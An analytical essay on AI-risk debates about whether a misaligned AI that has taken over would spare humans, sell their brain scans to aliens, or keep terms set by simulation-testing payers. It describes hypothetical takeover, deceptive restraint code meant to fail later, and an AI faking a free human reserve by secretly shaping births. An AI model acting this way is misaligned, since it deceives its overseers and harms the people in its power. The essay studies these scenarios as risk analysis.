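Unlike the payers, the victorious AI doesn't have to guess whom to copy. It could sell its scans of people to anyone who wants them. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares says he expects such sales, especially to nearby aliens, to matter far more than an insurance contract between civilisations. He calls the goods "brainstates", roughly what a brain scan records.

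In the 2023 comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he had already called the sale of brain states plausible and mentioned the possibility of an "alien zoo".

### Who might be buying

Soares considers two kinds of alien buyer. Some are neighbours whose territory the AI eventually reaches as it expands. Others are too far away to meet, or live in another branch, and have to trade acausally. Even if the acausal traders outbid the neighbours, he thinks the winner is more likely to be a coalition of kind aliens, perhaps including a few surviving human branches, than a near twin of humanity.

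The near twins have fewer resources to offer because so few of them survive. A commenter imagined that the pseudosuchians, the reptile group that includes crocodiles, had a 20% chance from the Triassic onwards of producing a civilisation that kept control of its AI, while only 0.01% of histories produced a humane human civilisation. The reptiles' descendants would then have 2,000 times as many resources to offer. Matolcsi, answering a similar point about crows, replied that some of those offering resources to save humans would remember fearing that an AI would kill their families, whereas no crow 50 million years ago worried about losing to the primates. The civilisations most motivated to save humans may therefore be among those with the fewest resources.

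If a neighbouring civilisation were at Matolcsi's minimum distance of 100 million light years, and it and the AI set out at the same time at close to the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years. The AI could easily store the scans until then, so it wouldn't need to keep anyone alive. The reachable universe has room for roughly 19 million civilisations spaced that far apart, though it may contain none.

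A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why aliens would want humans in a zoo if the AI doesn't, and suggested that the reason is that there are more aliens. If each civilisation independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of caring about humans, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 civilisations cares. The same calculation applies to any other interest in humans, including unpleasant ones.

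### Hiding from the AI or buying from it

Soares got the idea of alien buyers by simplifying Matolcsi's scheme. Suppose an alien civilisation controls the space around a planet whose inhabitants are about to build a misaligned AI. The aliens can hide, let the AI think it has won, and give it two stars if it gives one star to its makers. Or they can reveal themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers another star to live around.

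| | Hidden test | Open purchase |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | gives up 1 star and receives 2 | receives 1 star |
| Its makers | receive 1 star from the AI | receive 1 star from the aliens |
| The aliens | pay 2 stars to the AI | pay 1 star to the AI and 1 to its makers |

Everyone ends up with the same number of stars, so Soares concludes that the hiding achieves nothing. He adds that AIs will save copies of their makers only if they can predict that aliens buy such copies.

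The two methods are less alike in what happens to the people. In the hidden test, the AI has to behave well before it knows that anyone is watching, so the aliens can require the AI to leave people alive in their own world. In an open purchase, the aliens may arrive long after the AI has killed everyone, and then they can buy only what it kept. An AI would keep people alive for such a buyer only if it expected them to sell for enough extra to cover the cost of a 50-million-year wait.

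Matolcsi welcomed Soares's simplification as part of a wider concession but said he would still run some hidden tests. An AI that searched its whole reachable universe and found no friendly aliens would have no customers nearby and less reason to keep the scans. But if it knew that civilisations also run simulations of this situation, it would have to consider that it might be in one.

A sale between an AI and an alien civilisation might also be easier to arrange than any deal that included humans. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans can't read an AI's mind well enough to know whether it will keep a promise once it is much smarter, so the AI has no practical reason to keep one. Two superintelligences that could read each other's minds could better judge each other's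 promises. The supplement describes FairBot, a program that examines its opponent's code and cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. If a victorious AI could deal with an alien AI this way, the two could agree on a sale without consulting the humans.

Soares regards being sold as a form of death, because the AI would first destroy everyone's bodies. He doesn't think he has to mention alien buyers every time he warns that AI will kill people, just as someone who tells a friend to wear a seat belt needn't add that immortality might be real. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies, so a confident prediction of death has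 to be literally right. In his own estimates there, Greenblatt didn't count people as killed if the AI preserved their brains and revived them later.

### What each buyer would do with humans

A paperclip maximiser would sell human minds to whoever offered the most and wouldn't care what happened to them afterwards. How they lived would depend on why the buyer wanted them.

Some buyers might act out of reciprocity, saving humans because they hoped that others would have saved them, perhaps under the insurance contract that Matolcsi and Greenblatt describe. Such a buyer has a reason to find out what humans want, since it would hope for the same consideration from its own rescuers. It also has a reason to check whether humans deserve the help. According to Soares, the buyer would work out what civilisation humans would have become if they hadn't destroyed themselves, and save them only if that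 civilisation would have done the same for others. If their descendants would all have become total utilitarians and used every planet at home, giving none up to save others, a strict buyer would have no obligation to save them.

A kind buyer doesn't ask what humans would have done, so it is more forgiving, but it acts on its own idea of kindness. It might give people long, comfortable lives but never let them do anything dangerous, or separate them from relatives it thought made them unhappy. Soares points out that such kindness also uses resources that could have done good elsewhere.

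Other buyers might like humans but prefer them altered. Soares worries about people ending up "twisted according to how they prefer creatures to be". He compares this with how humans who decided to preserve the environment might still end the suffering of wild animals or adjust the landscape to their taste. A powerful being that cared about something like humans might do the same to humanity and end up with a facsimile, which Soares doesn't count as survival. Matolcsi's price list includes a reward for ending animal suffering on Earth, so at least one of the proposed payers would like to make such changes to other species.

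Buyers might also want humans for purposes unrelated to human welfare. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* mentions science as one reason to keep some humans. A scientist might run the same person through the same day thousands of times with small changes. Greenblatt raises the possibility, though he doubts it, of aliens who would spend a huge share of their wealth on performing rituals on the original civilisation. Such a ritual might last an hour and never be repeated.

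A scientific buyer may not need scans of all eight billion people. It could learn most of what it wanted to know from a few thousand, which the AI could make without noticeably delaying its expansion. An AI that expected only this kind of customer would keep just that small sample, and everyone else would die unscanned.

### Soares's forecast

If people want to expect something other than oblivion after a takeover, Soares suggests "some weird shit". He thinks a great many beings would bid to run a copy of a given person, but few of them would be that person's friends.

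Soares observes that when people imagine meeting aliens whom an AI has killed, they often say they would buy the aliens, give them nice things and teach them the meaning of friendship. They don't usually add "but only if the aliens would have done the same for us". Soares infers that the impulse comes from people's values and not from any agreement. He expects many alien buyers to act on their own values too, so their whims could matter a great deal compared with their contracts. He therefore forecasts a future that is "weird rather than nice".

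The observation seems right, and it suggests that most rescuers wouldn't be honouring a contract. It is weaker evidence that they would do something strange, because the human whim in Soares's example is a kind one. Whims could be good news if evolution tends to produce species with similar impulses, but a random buyer's whim could be almost anything if human kindness is an accident of human history. Nobody has met another civilisation, so the forecast depends largely on how typical Soares thinks humans are.

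His earlier arguments implied that buyers acting under a contract would be a vanishing share of the total, partly because they couldn't work out which AIs to pay. He withdrew the objection about identifying those AIs in his discussion with Matolcsi, and now grants that the share of aliens acting "out of contractual obligation" is not vanishingly small, though he gives no figure. He still thinks that imagining a sale to nearby aliens gives a better sense of who would be buying and why.

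Another participant in the discussion was more hopeful about contracts. They guessed that humanity had a 30% chance of surviving to a substantial extent through some sort of insurance trade, if it didn't first survive in some way that took fewer resources. They reasoned that the parties would be the aligned AIs that civilisations might have built, which could judge one another much better than present-day humans can.

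### How many species would pay

Greenblatt thinks payments to prevent extermination could be common. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he guesses that evolved species control about half of all resources, care a lot about not being exterminated, and are often willing to pay a moderate amount to save themselves or others. He thinks they could prevent the worst slaughter even if they controlled only a thousandth of all resources.

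He also gives a more cautious calculation, in which evolved life controls 1% of everything, weighted by measure, and spends a millionth of that share, or one part in 100 million of the total, on saving aliens from being killed. If the other 99% belongs to AIs that destroyed their makers, and all the universes are about as large as ours, each lost species gets a little over 200 galaxies. That is far more than the three galaxies an AI would lose by waiting a year at Ord's rate, and about as much as it would lose at Matolcsi's ceiling for rival aliens.

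Soares was willing to accept the 1%, as long as most of it belonged to species unlike humans. He doubted the millionth, because he expected species to help those closest to them before rescuing strangers. If only a thousandth of the rescue budget went to strangers, each lost species would get a fifth of a galaxy, which wouldn't make up for even one month's delay at Ord's rate.

Christiano had made a broader case for such spending in *But why would the AI kill us?*. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most human societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, including helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods whom people are fairly sure don't exist. These examples make it easier to believe that some aliens would pay for human survival, and also that some buyers would want humans for rituals. A species that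 spends a trillionth of its wealth on its gods might spend some of it on whatever it believes those gods want done with humans.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt lists aliens among those who might compensate an AI for keeping humans alive, whether it meets them in its own universe or trades with them acausally. Many of these aliens would be satisfied with the human brain states Soares describes, which for most purposes would be much easier to deliver than living people.

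### A copy for every buyer

Greenblatt points out that the AI can copy uploaded humans for free, so it could sell one copy to a ritual buyer and another to a kind buyer. Kind buyers therefore wouldn't have to outbid everyone else, as they would if there were only one set of humans to sell. He adds that much of the expense lies in saving people in the first place.

Buyers could split that first expense even if they shared no aims. If scanning everyone delayed the AI by a month, the AI would lose a quarter of a galaxy, which 26 buyers could more than cover by giving a hundredth of a galaxy each. Buyers who wanted humans for experiments might end up funding most of the scans that a kind buyer later used to give people good lives.

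Suppose one buyer runs a person through something terrible in a laboratory, and kind buyers then run extra copies of the same person. The extra copies do nothing for the copy in the laboratory.

| Good copies added | Share of copies with good lives | Copies with terrible lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 |

Someone who thinks of the copies as lottery tickets might be reassured by the last row, since most copies are now in good situations, but it is no improvement for anyone who wants less suffering. The commenter who gave the 30% estimate was sympathetic to caring about the fraction of copies in good situations, but gave higher priority to reducing the amount of a person's existence spent in terrible ones. Greenblatt acknowledged that people might not want their uploads used in "crazy alien rituals".

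Even the fraction of copies treated well might not improve much. One star could support more than ten thousand populations of uploads, so a single generous buyer's copies could far outnumber a handful of badly treated ones. But a cruel or merely curious buyer could run just as many for the same energy. The answer to Soares's question about what people should expect would then depend on how many copies each buyer wanted to run and for how long, and kind buyers have no obvious reason to want more. A kind buyer might think one good life per person was enough, while a scientist would want to run the same people again to repeat experiments.

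Kind buyers could instead ask the AI not to sell to anyone else, but this would cost much more than buying a copy. If a thousand other buyers would each pay a hundredth of a galaxy for a copy, a kind buyer would have to offer the AI more than ten galaxies to keep the scans off the market. Its own copy would cost only a hundredth of a galaxy. The kind buyer would also have to make its offer before the first sale, because anyone who already owned a copy could make more.

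Copying doesn't help people who are still alive in their own bodies. There is only one original population, so a buyer that wants it left in peace on Earth has to compete with a buyer that wants it for a ritual.

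## Which terms the payers could enforce

A buyer who wants people left in peace on Earth can only grant or withhold payment, based on a prediction or a test of the AI's behavior. The buyer can't send inspectors into the AI's branch, hear complaints from the spared humans or punish anyone. Even an AI that misbehaves in a test might get a server to run on, so the payment is the main thing it stands to lose.

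How firmly a term holds therefore depends on how much of the expected reward the AI would lose by breaking it. Let *e* be what the AI saves in its own branch by breaking a term, *m* the payment, and *v* the amount by which breaking the term lowers its chance of getting that payment. As before, *p* is the measure of the payers' branch. The AI keeps the term if

*pvm* > (1 − *p*)*e*.

This is the condition for choosing living people over scans, with *v* added. Anything the AI saves inside a test doesn't count, because the planets there are simulated. Suppose the branches have equal measure and the AI must give up one planet to keep a term. If breaking the term would certainly lose the AI its payment, any payment over one planet is enough. If breaking it would lower the chance of payment by only one percentage point, the payers have to offer more than a hundred planets.

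| Term | What the payers can see in a test | What holds the AI to it in base reality |
|---|---|---|
| No mass killing once the AI is in control | Whether people are alive | The chance that it is in a test |
| A billion years of freedom | The code the AI writes to restrain itself | That code |
| A good life for the inhabitants | How people live until the test ends | The AI's guess about what the payers would approve |

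A ban on mass killing after the takeover is the easiest term to enforce, because the payers would almost certainly notice a violation. Deaths during the takeover are just as visible, but the payers can't offer enough to prevent them. Compliance with Matolcsi's rule that the AI should interfere as little as possible is harder to judge. The payers can see each intervention, but to find out whether a milder one would have worked, they would have to rerun the test from that moment and try it.

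### Terms that nobody can define

According to Matolcsi, Soares argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that nobody knows how to point an AI at what humans really want. This part of the alignment problem would remain unsolved even if the AI were willing to give people something. For example, an AI told to provide "a good life" might keep everyone pleasantly sedated.

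Matolcsi replies that the AI only has to predict what would earn the reward. If so, the payers don't need a clause against sedation, because a capable AI could foresee that they would be appalled. This is a good answer to the crudest loopholes, since the reward then depends on the payers' verdict rather than the wording of the offer. For subtler loopholes, the AI has to predict that verdict well, and the payers have to judge well.

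To predict the verdict, the AI first has to work out who the payers are. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a forum post, describes a related scheme in which simulators make powerful beings believe that they rule their universe and reward those who treat weaker agents kindly. In a 2025 comment on the post, Matolcsi asked how an AI would know what counted as an agent, or why it should protect existing agents rather than create new ones. He granted that every proposal of this kind has this problem to some extent. An AI could just as well wonder whether its simulators cared about octopuses, or were crystal people who hated to see rocks broken.

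The post's author answered that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, since there are enough stars for everyone. Matolcsi agreed that there was room for humans and mosquitoes, but thought there wouldn't be enough for everyone if "agent" and "existing" were defined loosely enough.

He would start with a much narrower group: the winners of the AI race, both humans and misaligned AIs, in branches that split off after the release of ChatGPT. Once these winners had settled terms among themselves, they could trade with more distant parties, though he expects this to get harder as the minds become stranger. Starting with this group would make the AI's task much easier, because the payers would share recent history with the spared humans, and the AI could learn from the people around it what the payers mean by freedom. But this works only if those branches contain enough payers, which Soares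 doubts.

Even an AI that knew who the payers were would be unsure about details, but a large payment can make it careful about them. If it could win 2,000 galaxies, and some courtesy to the humans had a one-in-a-trillion chance of deciding the payers' verdict, it should be willing to give up almost 200 planets for that courtesy (again assuming equal measure and a hundred billion planets per galaxy). If it could win only ten planets, the courtesy would be worth less than a hundred-billionth of a planet. So payers who can't define a good life might still secure something close to a good life for the humans by offering far more than the AI gives up and paying nothing for a poor attempt. This stops working once the AI can predict exactly what the payers will accept.

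The payers could also judge badly. An AI in training can earn upvotes by flattering people, and a victorious AI might learn to make a reserve look free. It could ensure that nobody asked to leave, perhaps by secretly influencing which children were born. The payers' AIs would have a better chance of noticing this than a human rater, because they could read the simulated AI's thoughts and trace why the inhabitants seemed content. But if the payers themselves had a strange idea of freedom, the AI would have every reason to provide that kind of freedom.

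### Terms that outlast the test

Once the AI has spread far enough through space to be sure it is in base reality, only the change it made to its own code still protects the people there.

Matolcsi would have the payers' superintelligent AIs check whether the tested AI has made sure that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans on Earth. The payers would still have to predict a billion years of behavior from a piece of code.

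For the promise to have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, the code's chance of failing in any one year must be no more than about one in ten billion. If the payers could only establish that the yearly chance was below one in a million, there might be an even chance that the promise would fail within 700,000 years. The promise would also have to carry over to the AI's successors. If it had a 99.99% chance of surviving each redesign, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 of them.

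Matolcsi answers that an AI has to solve this problem for its own goals anyway. It would then have the technique, but not the same motive to apply it to its promise to humans. A paperclip maximiser wants its successors to keep making paperclips, so it will look for any drift away from that goal. If the promise fades after the test, it loses no paperclips and may gain a planet to use for making more. The promise is safe only if the AI has changed so thoroughly that it guards the promise as carefully as its paperclip goal.

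A young AI might prefer to write a restraint that looked secure but later failed. In a test, this would be a bad gamble because the examiners would be far more intelligent than the AI. Base reality has no examiners, but an AI that can't tell whether it is in a test has to write the same code either way. The test version of the bargain seems strongest to me on this point.

The restraint also has to specify what the AI may and may not do, which brings back the problem of definition. While the AI thinks it may be in a test, it can be guided by the verdict it expects, but the code has to keep working after the AI stops expecting one. A rule against killing humans wouldn't stop the AI from preventing births. A rule to do whatever the payers would approve avoids that gap, but it requires the AI's successors to spend a billion years predicting the wishes of people they may believe don't exist.

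A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* doubted that humanity could secure such a long promise. The commenter argued that someone with only a small chance of winning a fight over a pie can expect to negotiate only a small share of it, and that running simulations doesn't enlarge the share. If humanity's chance of success is worth one year of survival, people get one year. The commenter saw no particular reason for the figure to be a year, an hour or a billion years.

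Greenblatt agreed with the principle but thought that even a very small share would be enough to keep people from being killed. A bargain that spares people for only a year is also unlikely, because nearly all of the AI's loss comes from the initial delay. At Ord's rate, a one-year delay loses the AI about 300 billion planets, while leaving people the Earth for the next billion years loses it one more. An offer large enough to get people through the first year will therefore almost always be large enough to let them keep the Earth afterwards. The commenter's worry applies better to an AI that isn't ready to expand and loses nothing by waiting. For that AI, the Earth itself is the main sacrifice, and a tiny offer might secure people only a limited time there.

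### Choices the AI makes too early

Greenblatt's worry about timing applies while the AI is still bad at predicting the payers. Suppose it puts the chance of payment at 5% whether or not the payers intend to pay. It will treat people the same way in both cases, so the payers have no reason to pay for its early choices. An AI that works this out will lower its estimate. The trade works only if the AI's estimate rises when the payers are more willing to pay.

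A published offer helps only a little, since people can write one without meaning to honour it. One commenter suggested that the AI could spare people until it could run powerful simulations of its own, then kill them if the trade fell through. Greenblatt replied that by then the AI would already have made most of the sacrifice.

Another commenter thought the AI's early ignorance might help humanity. Even if alignment is so hard that humans never had a chance, the AI can't know this without studying how capable humans are, and to pass the test it would presumably have to commit itself before studying them. A reply pointed out that in ordinary acausal trade, superintelligences can take as long as they like to work things out.

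Both can be right, because they describe different versions of the bargain. In Matolcsi's version, the payers can impose a deadline that stops the AI from learning that they are unlikely to exist, but the deadline also stops it from learning in any detail what they want. An early deadline is therefore useful for a simple term, such as not killing people, but bad for a subtle one.

### An AI that ignores the offer

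The payers can't enforce any term on an AI that doesn't take the offer seriously. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to trade a planet it can see for a reward from unseen simulators. He guesses that an AI with this attitude wouldn't manage a complicated takeover, but he isn't sure, because some people are shrewd about politics and deception but would never act on a simulation argument.

Several commenters thought this outcome quite likely. One complained that people confused about anthropic reasoning (reasoning about which of many possible observers one is) were assuming that an AI would share their confusion. Another argued that an AI open to such arguments would fall for anyone's extravagant promise, and so would never take over the world. One reply was that the offer isn't a trick, since the AI gets more resources in expectation by accepting. That holds if the AI assigns the payers a reasonable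 probability. If it gives them one chance in a trillion and accepts because the reward is enormous, anyone who promises a larger one can exploit it.

Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will use something like causal decision theory, which would lead it to ignore trade between branches. Actual tests might still influence such an AI, because its good behaviour in a test would cause the payers to reward it.

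### Sparing people in a few branches

Payers who can't offer enough to save everyone might still save a fraction of people. In his debate with Greenblatt, Soares gave a simple way to calculate the size of an offer. If humanity keeps control in one part in *X* of reality and spends one part in *Y* of its universe on the AI's goals, the offer is worth 1/(*XY*) of a universe to the AI. This gives the AI some reason to spare people if it is more than the AI would lose by sparing them.

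If *X* is a thousand and *Y* is ten million, the offer is worth about two of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. That is much more than the quarter of a galaxy the AI would lose from a month's delay. If *X* is a million instead, the offer is worth 0.002 galaxies, less than 1% of that loss.

The AI can't usefully accept 1% of a month's delay, which is about seven hours. But it can toss quantum coins, as Soares suggests, and spare people only if the coins land a certain way. If it spares people only when seven coins all come up heads, which happens in one branch out of 128, it loses an average of 0.25/128 galaxies, or a little under 0.002, so the offer just covers the loss.

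| What the payers ask for in return for 0.002 galaxies | What the AI loses on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in every branch | 0.25 galaxies | It refuses, and everyone dies |
| Survival in at least one branch in 128 | 0.00195 galaxies | It accepts, and people survive in 0.8% of its branches |
| Survival in some branches, with no minimum | Almost nothing | It tosses thirty coins, and people survive in about one branch in a billion |

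The payers must reward the AI for its policy, so they need to see in the test how many coins it tosses and what it will do on each result. If they rewarded it only when the people in the test survived, its expected reward would be proportional to the number of branches in which it spared people. A maximiser would then spare people in every branch if the rate of reward exceeded its losses, and in none if it didn't.

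For someone facing a takeover, survival in 0.8% of branches looks much like a 0.8% chance of living. That is better than nothing, and it might be the most that a civilisation with a very small chance of success could secure. But payers with enough resources to save everyone should specify the fraction of branches they want, because an AI aiming at minimal compliance would choose the smallest fraction that satisfied the bargain.

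### Whether the payers would keep their word

Neither the AI nor the payers can force the other to keep the bargain. Wei Dai doubted that people today could bind their later selves. He concluded that the argument is much weaker because nobody knows what humans will decide once they are safe.

One commenter answered that a young AI wouldn't know either, but might put the chance that the payers keep their word at one half and still accept. This is right on Matolcsi's original terms. Ten planets at even odds are worth five, and with equal measure the offer is good if the chance is above one in ten. More generally, if only a fraction of the payers pay, those who do can make up for the others by paying more.

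Matolcsi draws a comparison with a child who promises a hundred-millionth of a future fortune. One objection is that people today care less about each extra dollar partly because they run out of good ways to spend it, while a future utilitarian who could turn every galaxy into happy lives would feel the loss of even a hundred-millionth much more.

Soares doesn't think the payers need to make a promise. He uses Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a traveller is dying in the desert and a driver who can read his intentions will give him a lift only if he is really going to pay on reaching town. Soares says he would pay at the cash machine because, when he imagines not paying, he imagines having died in the desert. He expects some competent civilisations to reason the same way, and to pay whoever could have saved the branches in which their own history went wrong.

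DiGiovanni described the same case differently. Before the journey, the traveller is better off if the driver predicts that he will pay, but once he is at the cash machine, he is better off keeping the money. Wei Dai was puzzled that someone who cared only about the one real world would want to overrule a later self who knew more about it. He also said that he no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, which recommends paying, and that his future self would follow it only if it still seemed right.

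The payers would be like the traveller who has already reached town. Whether they pay depends on how they reason and whom they care about. Greenblatt thinks an advance commitment matters only under fairly narrow assumptions, including that the payers care less about other branches than about their own. People who care equally about both will still have a reason to pay when the time comes. Matolcsi fears that he would stop caring, so he would need a commitment.

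Doubt about later humans weakens some terms more than others. People a million years from now will probably still recognise a massacre, but they may have very different ideas about freedom or a good life. Nobody in 2024 could promise that they would apply today's ideas.

### The people inside the tests

A test that can catch an AI killing people must include people it can kill, or something the AI can't tell from people. If the AI could detect the p-zombies and actors Matolcsi proposes, he would use conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make even those who suffered badly grateful for their lives. He still prefers actors, because not everyone believes that happiness later can make up for every harm.

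*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* suggests that the simulators replace people with actors only when the tested ruler decides to torture them, and move the real people out of the simulation. The simulators might also skip the calculations that involve suffering and guess the results. If the ruler noticed an inconsistency, they would rewind its thoughts and edit them. A commenter doubted that anyone could deceive every part of a superintelligence's mind this way. The author replied that the tested beings needn't be superintelligent, and that the simulators would have a friendly superintelligence to help them.

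The payers run tests to find out how an AI in base reality would behave. Even if they succeed in editing the tested AI's thoughts, the more they interfere with its reasoning, the less they learn from the test. Matolcsi considers a different kind of tampering and isn't sure it would be ethical to do that to a mind the payers had created.

The number of simulated people at risk depends on which AI the payers hope to influence. One test with a large enough reward would suffice for an AI that maximises its expected number of planets. That test would put eight billion people through a takeover, and a million tests would put eight quadrillion through one. Matolcsi favours many tests because some AIs might base their decision on how many of their copies are in simulations, rather than on how much each copy stands to gain. If the simulated people are conscious, influencing those AIs could terrify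 far more people than the bargain saves.

Greenblatt suggests predicting the AI without simulating it. This might avoid the problem, but Matolcsi is unsure whether anyone can accurately predict such a complex agent without creating experiences.

Actors can't stand in for the AI. If the payers refused to create conscious AIs, a conscious AI in base reality would know that it wasn't in a test, and so had nothing to gain from sparing people. Matolcsi accepts that the tests may have to include conscious AIs, and thinks the payers would owe all of them a life worth having, even the ones that refused to cooperate.

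That obligation leaves a gap, because an AI might be constantly miserable and still want to keep running until it had turned the universe into paperclips. It could conclude that decent payers would never have created it, so it must be in base reality and could safely kill everyone. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely, and he would rather accept the risk than create miserable minds to remove it.

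## Whether the people spared would endorse the outcome

Matolcsi wants every mind that the payers create for their tests to end up glad it exists, but he doesn't set that standard for the people a victorious AI spares. The AI gets its first ten planets for leaving those people alone, whether or not they like the outcome. Their opinion affects how many planets the AI gets only if it also wants the ten extra planets offered for improving the Earth.

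People could endorse the outcome in three senses. Those facing a takeover might accept the bargain beforehand because the alternative is death. Those living under it might approve once they knew the facts. Those who gave up resources for it might think it through and still be glad they did.

### How the answers can differ

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi would reward the AI for improvements that his future self approves of and that the inhabitants "don't really disapprove of". Suppose the AI stops predators from killing their prey, and the people offering the reward approve. One inhabitant in ten likes the change, one in twenty objects, and the rest never notice. The AI could plausibly claim its reward even though the inhabitants as a whole haven't approved the change. Now suppose nine inhabitants in ten want to live for a thousand years,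 but the people offering the reward think this unwise. The AI would earn nothing by extending the inhabitants' lives, so the inhabitants have at most a veto.

Choosing the bargain over death is even weaker evidence of endorsement. Someone who hands a robber her wallet would rather lose it than be shot, but she doesn't approve of the robbery. People could also be wrong to think they would reject the outcome. A man might insist today that he would rather die than live under a machine, then find after twenty years on a reserve that he enjoys his life.

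Asking people beforehand also leaves out nearly everyone the bargain affects. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived to 80, a hundred million would be born every year, or 10¹⁷ over Matolcsi's billion years. That is more than 12 million people for each person alive at the takeover. Without the bargain, these people would never exist, whereas those alive at the takeover would die. This raises what Parfit called the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying that a choice wronged people who would not otherwise exist, if their lives are worth living. But they could still condemn the takeover, even if they were glad to exist and grateful for how the AI treated them.

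### The case for endorsement

Matolcsi asks only that people live on and keep trying to improve the Earth, an outcome that people with very different ideals could accept. A monk and a physicist, for example, could both carry on much as before, and neither would have to accept an AI's idea of a perfect world.

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt doubts that people would typically find it extremely bad if the AI eventually left humans in control of only the Earth and the solar system, though he isn't sure. He accepts that people care about humanity's future, but suspects that this concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of stars humans control.

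Turchin makes a similar point about a more generous settlement, in which the AI gives humans a millionth of all resources. He says that for the humans this would be like living in a less dense universe. Ord counts 10²¹ reachable stars, so they would have 10¹⁵. If those stars were spread evenly, each would be about a hundred times farther from its neighbours than stars are now. Travel would be less convenient, but it is hard to see the sparser universe as a tragedy if nobody remembers a fuller one.

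None of this means approving of the takeover. Matolcsi says people generally dislike the idea of AIs ruling over humanity. He agrees with Christiano that a takeover would be "a serious and irreversible decision by our society", and probably a mistake even if it didn't kill billions. He adds that keeping the Earth and losing everything else would still be a huge tragedy for anyone who thinks value grows in line with resources.

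### Losing lives and losing the future

Habryka thinks most of the harm from an AI takeover would be the loss of humanity's future rather than the deaths. When Greenblatt proposed warning people that a takeover would probably kill billions, Habryka replied that this was the wrong order of magnitude. He argued that a few billion deaths would undo a few decades of population growth, which he called "basically nothing in the big picture." He believes most people share this view. He says he has never met anyone outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, who judges outcomes by welfare and counts only the people alive now.

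Two standard definitions in the study of catastrophic risk support him. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. One of its examples is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A reserve whose guardian forbids advanced AI for a billion years looks a lot like that. One complication is that the AI is itself intelligent life from Earth, so some of the potential might survive if it filled the galaxies with minds living worthwhile lives, but not if it filled them with paperclips.

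In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes inescapable dystopias, even some that their inhabitants want. By his standard, the takeover would still have been an existential catastrophe even if everyone on the reserve approved of the arrangement.

How much a reserve would save depends on how value grows with resources. The table uses Ord's figures and treats every reachable star as if it were the Sun. In the middle column, value is proportional to the energy humans control. In the last column, each doubling of energy above humanity's present use adds the same amount of value.

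| What humans keep | Share of the potential, if value is proportional to energy | Share of the potential, if each doubling counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 5 × 10⁻³¹ | 12% |
| The Sun's whole output | 10⁻²¹ | 39% |
| A millionth of the reachable stars | one millionth | 83% |
| All the reachable stars | 100% | 100% |

Greenblatt says that he, like Habryka, mostly cares about the long-term future and about scale, which puts both of them close to the middle column. They disagree about where other people stand. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested something close to this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) by asking people to compare a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the step from 80% to everyone was a greater loss than the step from peace to 80%.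 When the researchers added that humanity would have a very long and wonderful future if it didn't die out, about three quarters thought so.

The participants weren't asked about survivors confined to one planet, so the study doesn't settle the argument. But it suggests that Greenblatt may be right about people's first reaction, and Habryka about what they would think after hearing a description of the future they were losing. Spared humans who knew what their species might have become could therefore approve of the outcome less than those who didn't.

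Ranking disasters by how many people die can give the opposite order from ranking them by who controls the future. Greenblatt thinks a takeover by a misaligned AI would be worse than human extinction in a pandemic. After a pandemic, other primates or their relatives would probably evolve into a new civilisation, and he feels better about that civilisation than about the AI. A takeover followed by a reserve might kill far fewer people than such a pandemic, but it would leave the galaxies to the AI for good instead of to somebody else.

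Émile Torres, in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), sorts views about human extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, for instance because people die in terror. Someone with this view should consider the bargain a great success, since a reserve prevents the deaths and they see no further loss in extinction itself. Other philosophers think extinction does involve a further loss, such as the good lives that future people would have lived, and for them a reserve saves only part of what a takeover would destroy. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity did not exist. They could still oppose a massacre, but would have no reason to want people to keep having children for a billion years.

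Matolcsi accused Soares and Yudkowsky of warning parents that AI will kill their children while being unwilling to spend even a billionth of humanity's future resources to prevent it. He respects utilitarians who openly care most about filling the universe with good lives, but he thinks they should stop appealing to people's feelings about their children. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, strongly agreed.

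In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". They would like humanity to build minds that surpass it one day, but not by killing everyone who is in the way. Someone could think the deaths of eight billion people dreadful and still refuse the trade. At Matolcsi's maximum of 200 galaxies for a year's delay, the trade would leave about 20 trillion planets unsettled to save one, and that person might believe that settling them would do more good. Matolcsi's complaint about candour is still fair, because most parents who hear the warning would probably want to know that the speaker would turn down the trade.

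### Living at the AI's discretion

On an intact Earth, people might go their whole lives without noticing the AI, but on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, their freedom would still depend on what it could do to them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their lives at will. A slave with a kind master may do as she likes, but she isn't free because she needs his permission. Pettit calls this domination, and it exists even if the master never uses his power.

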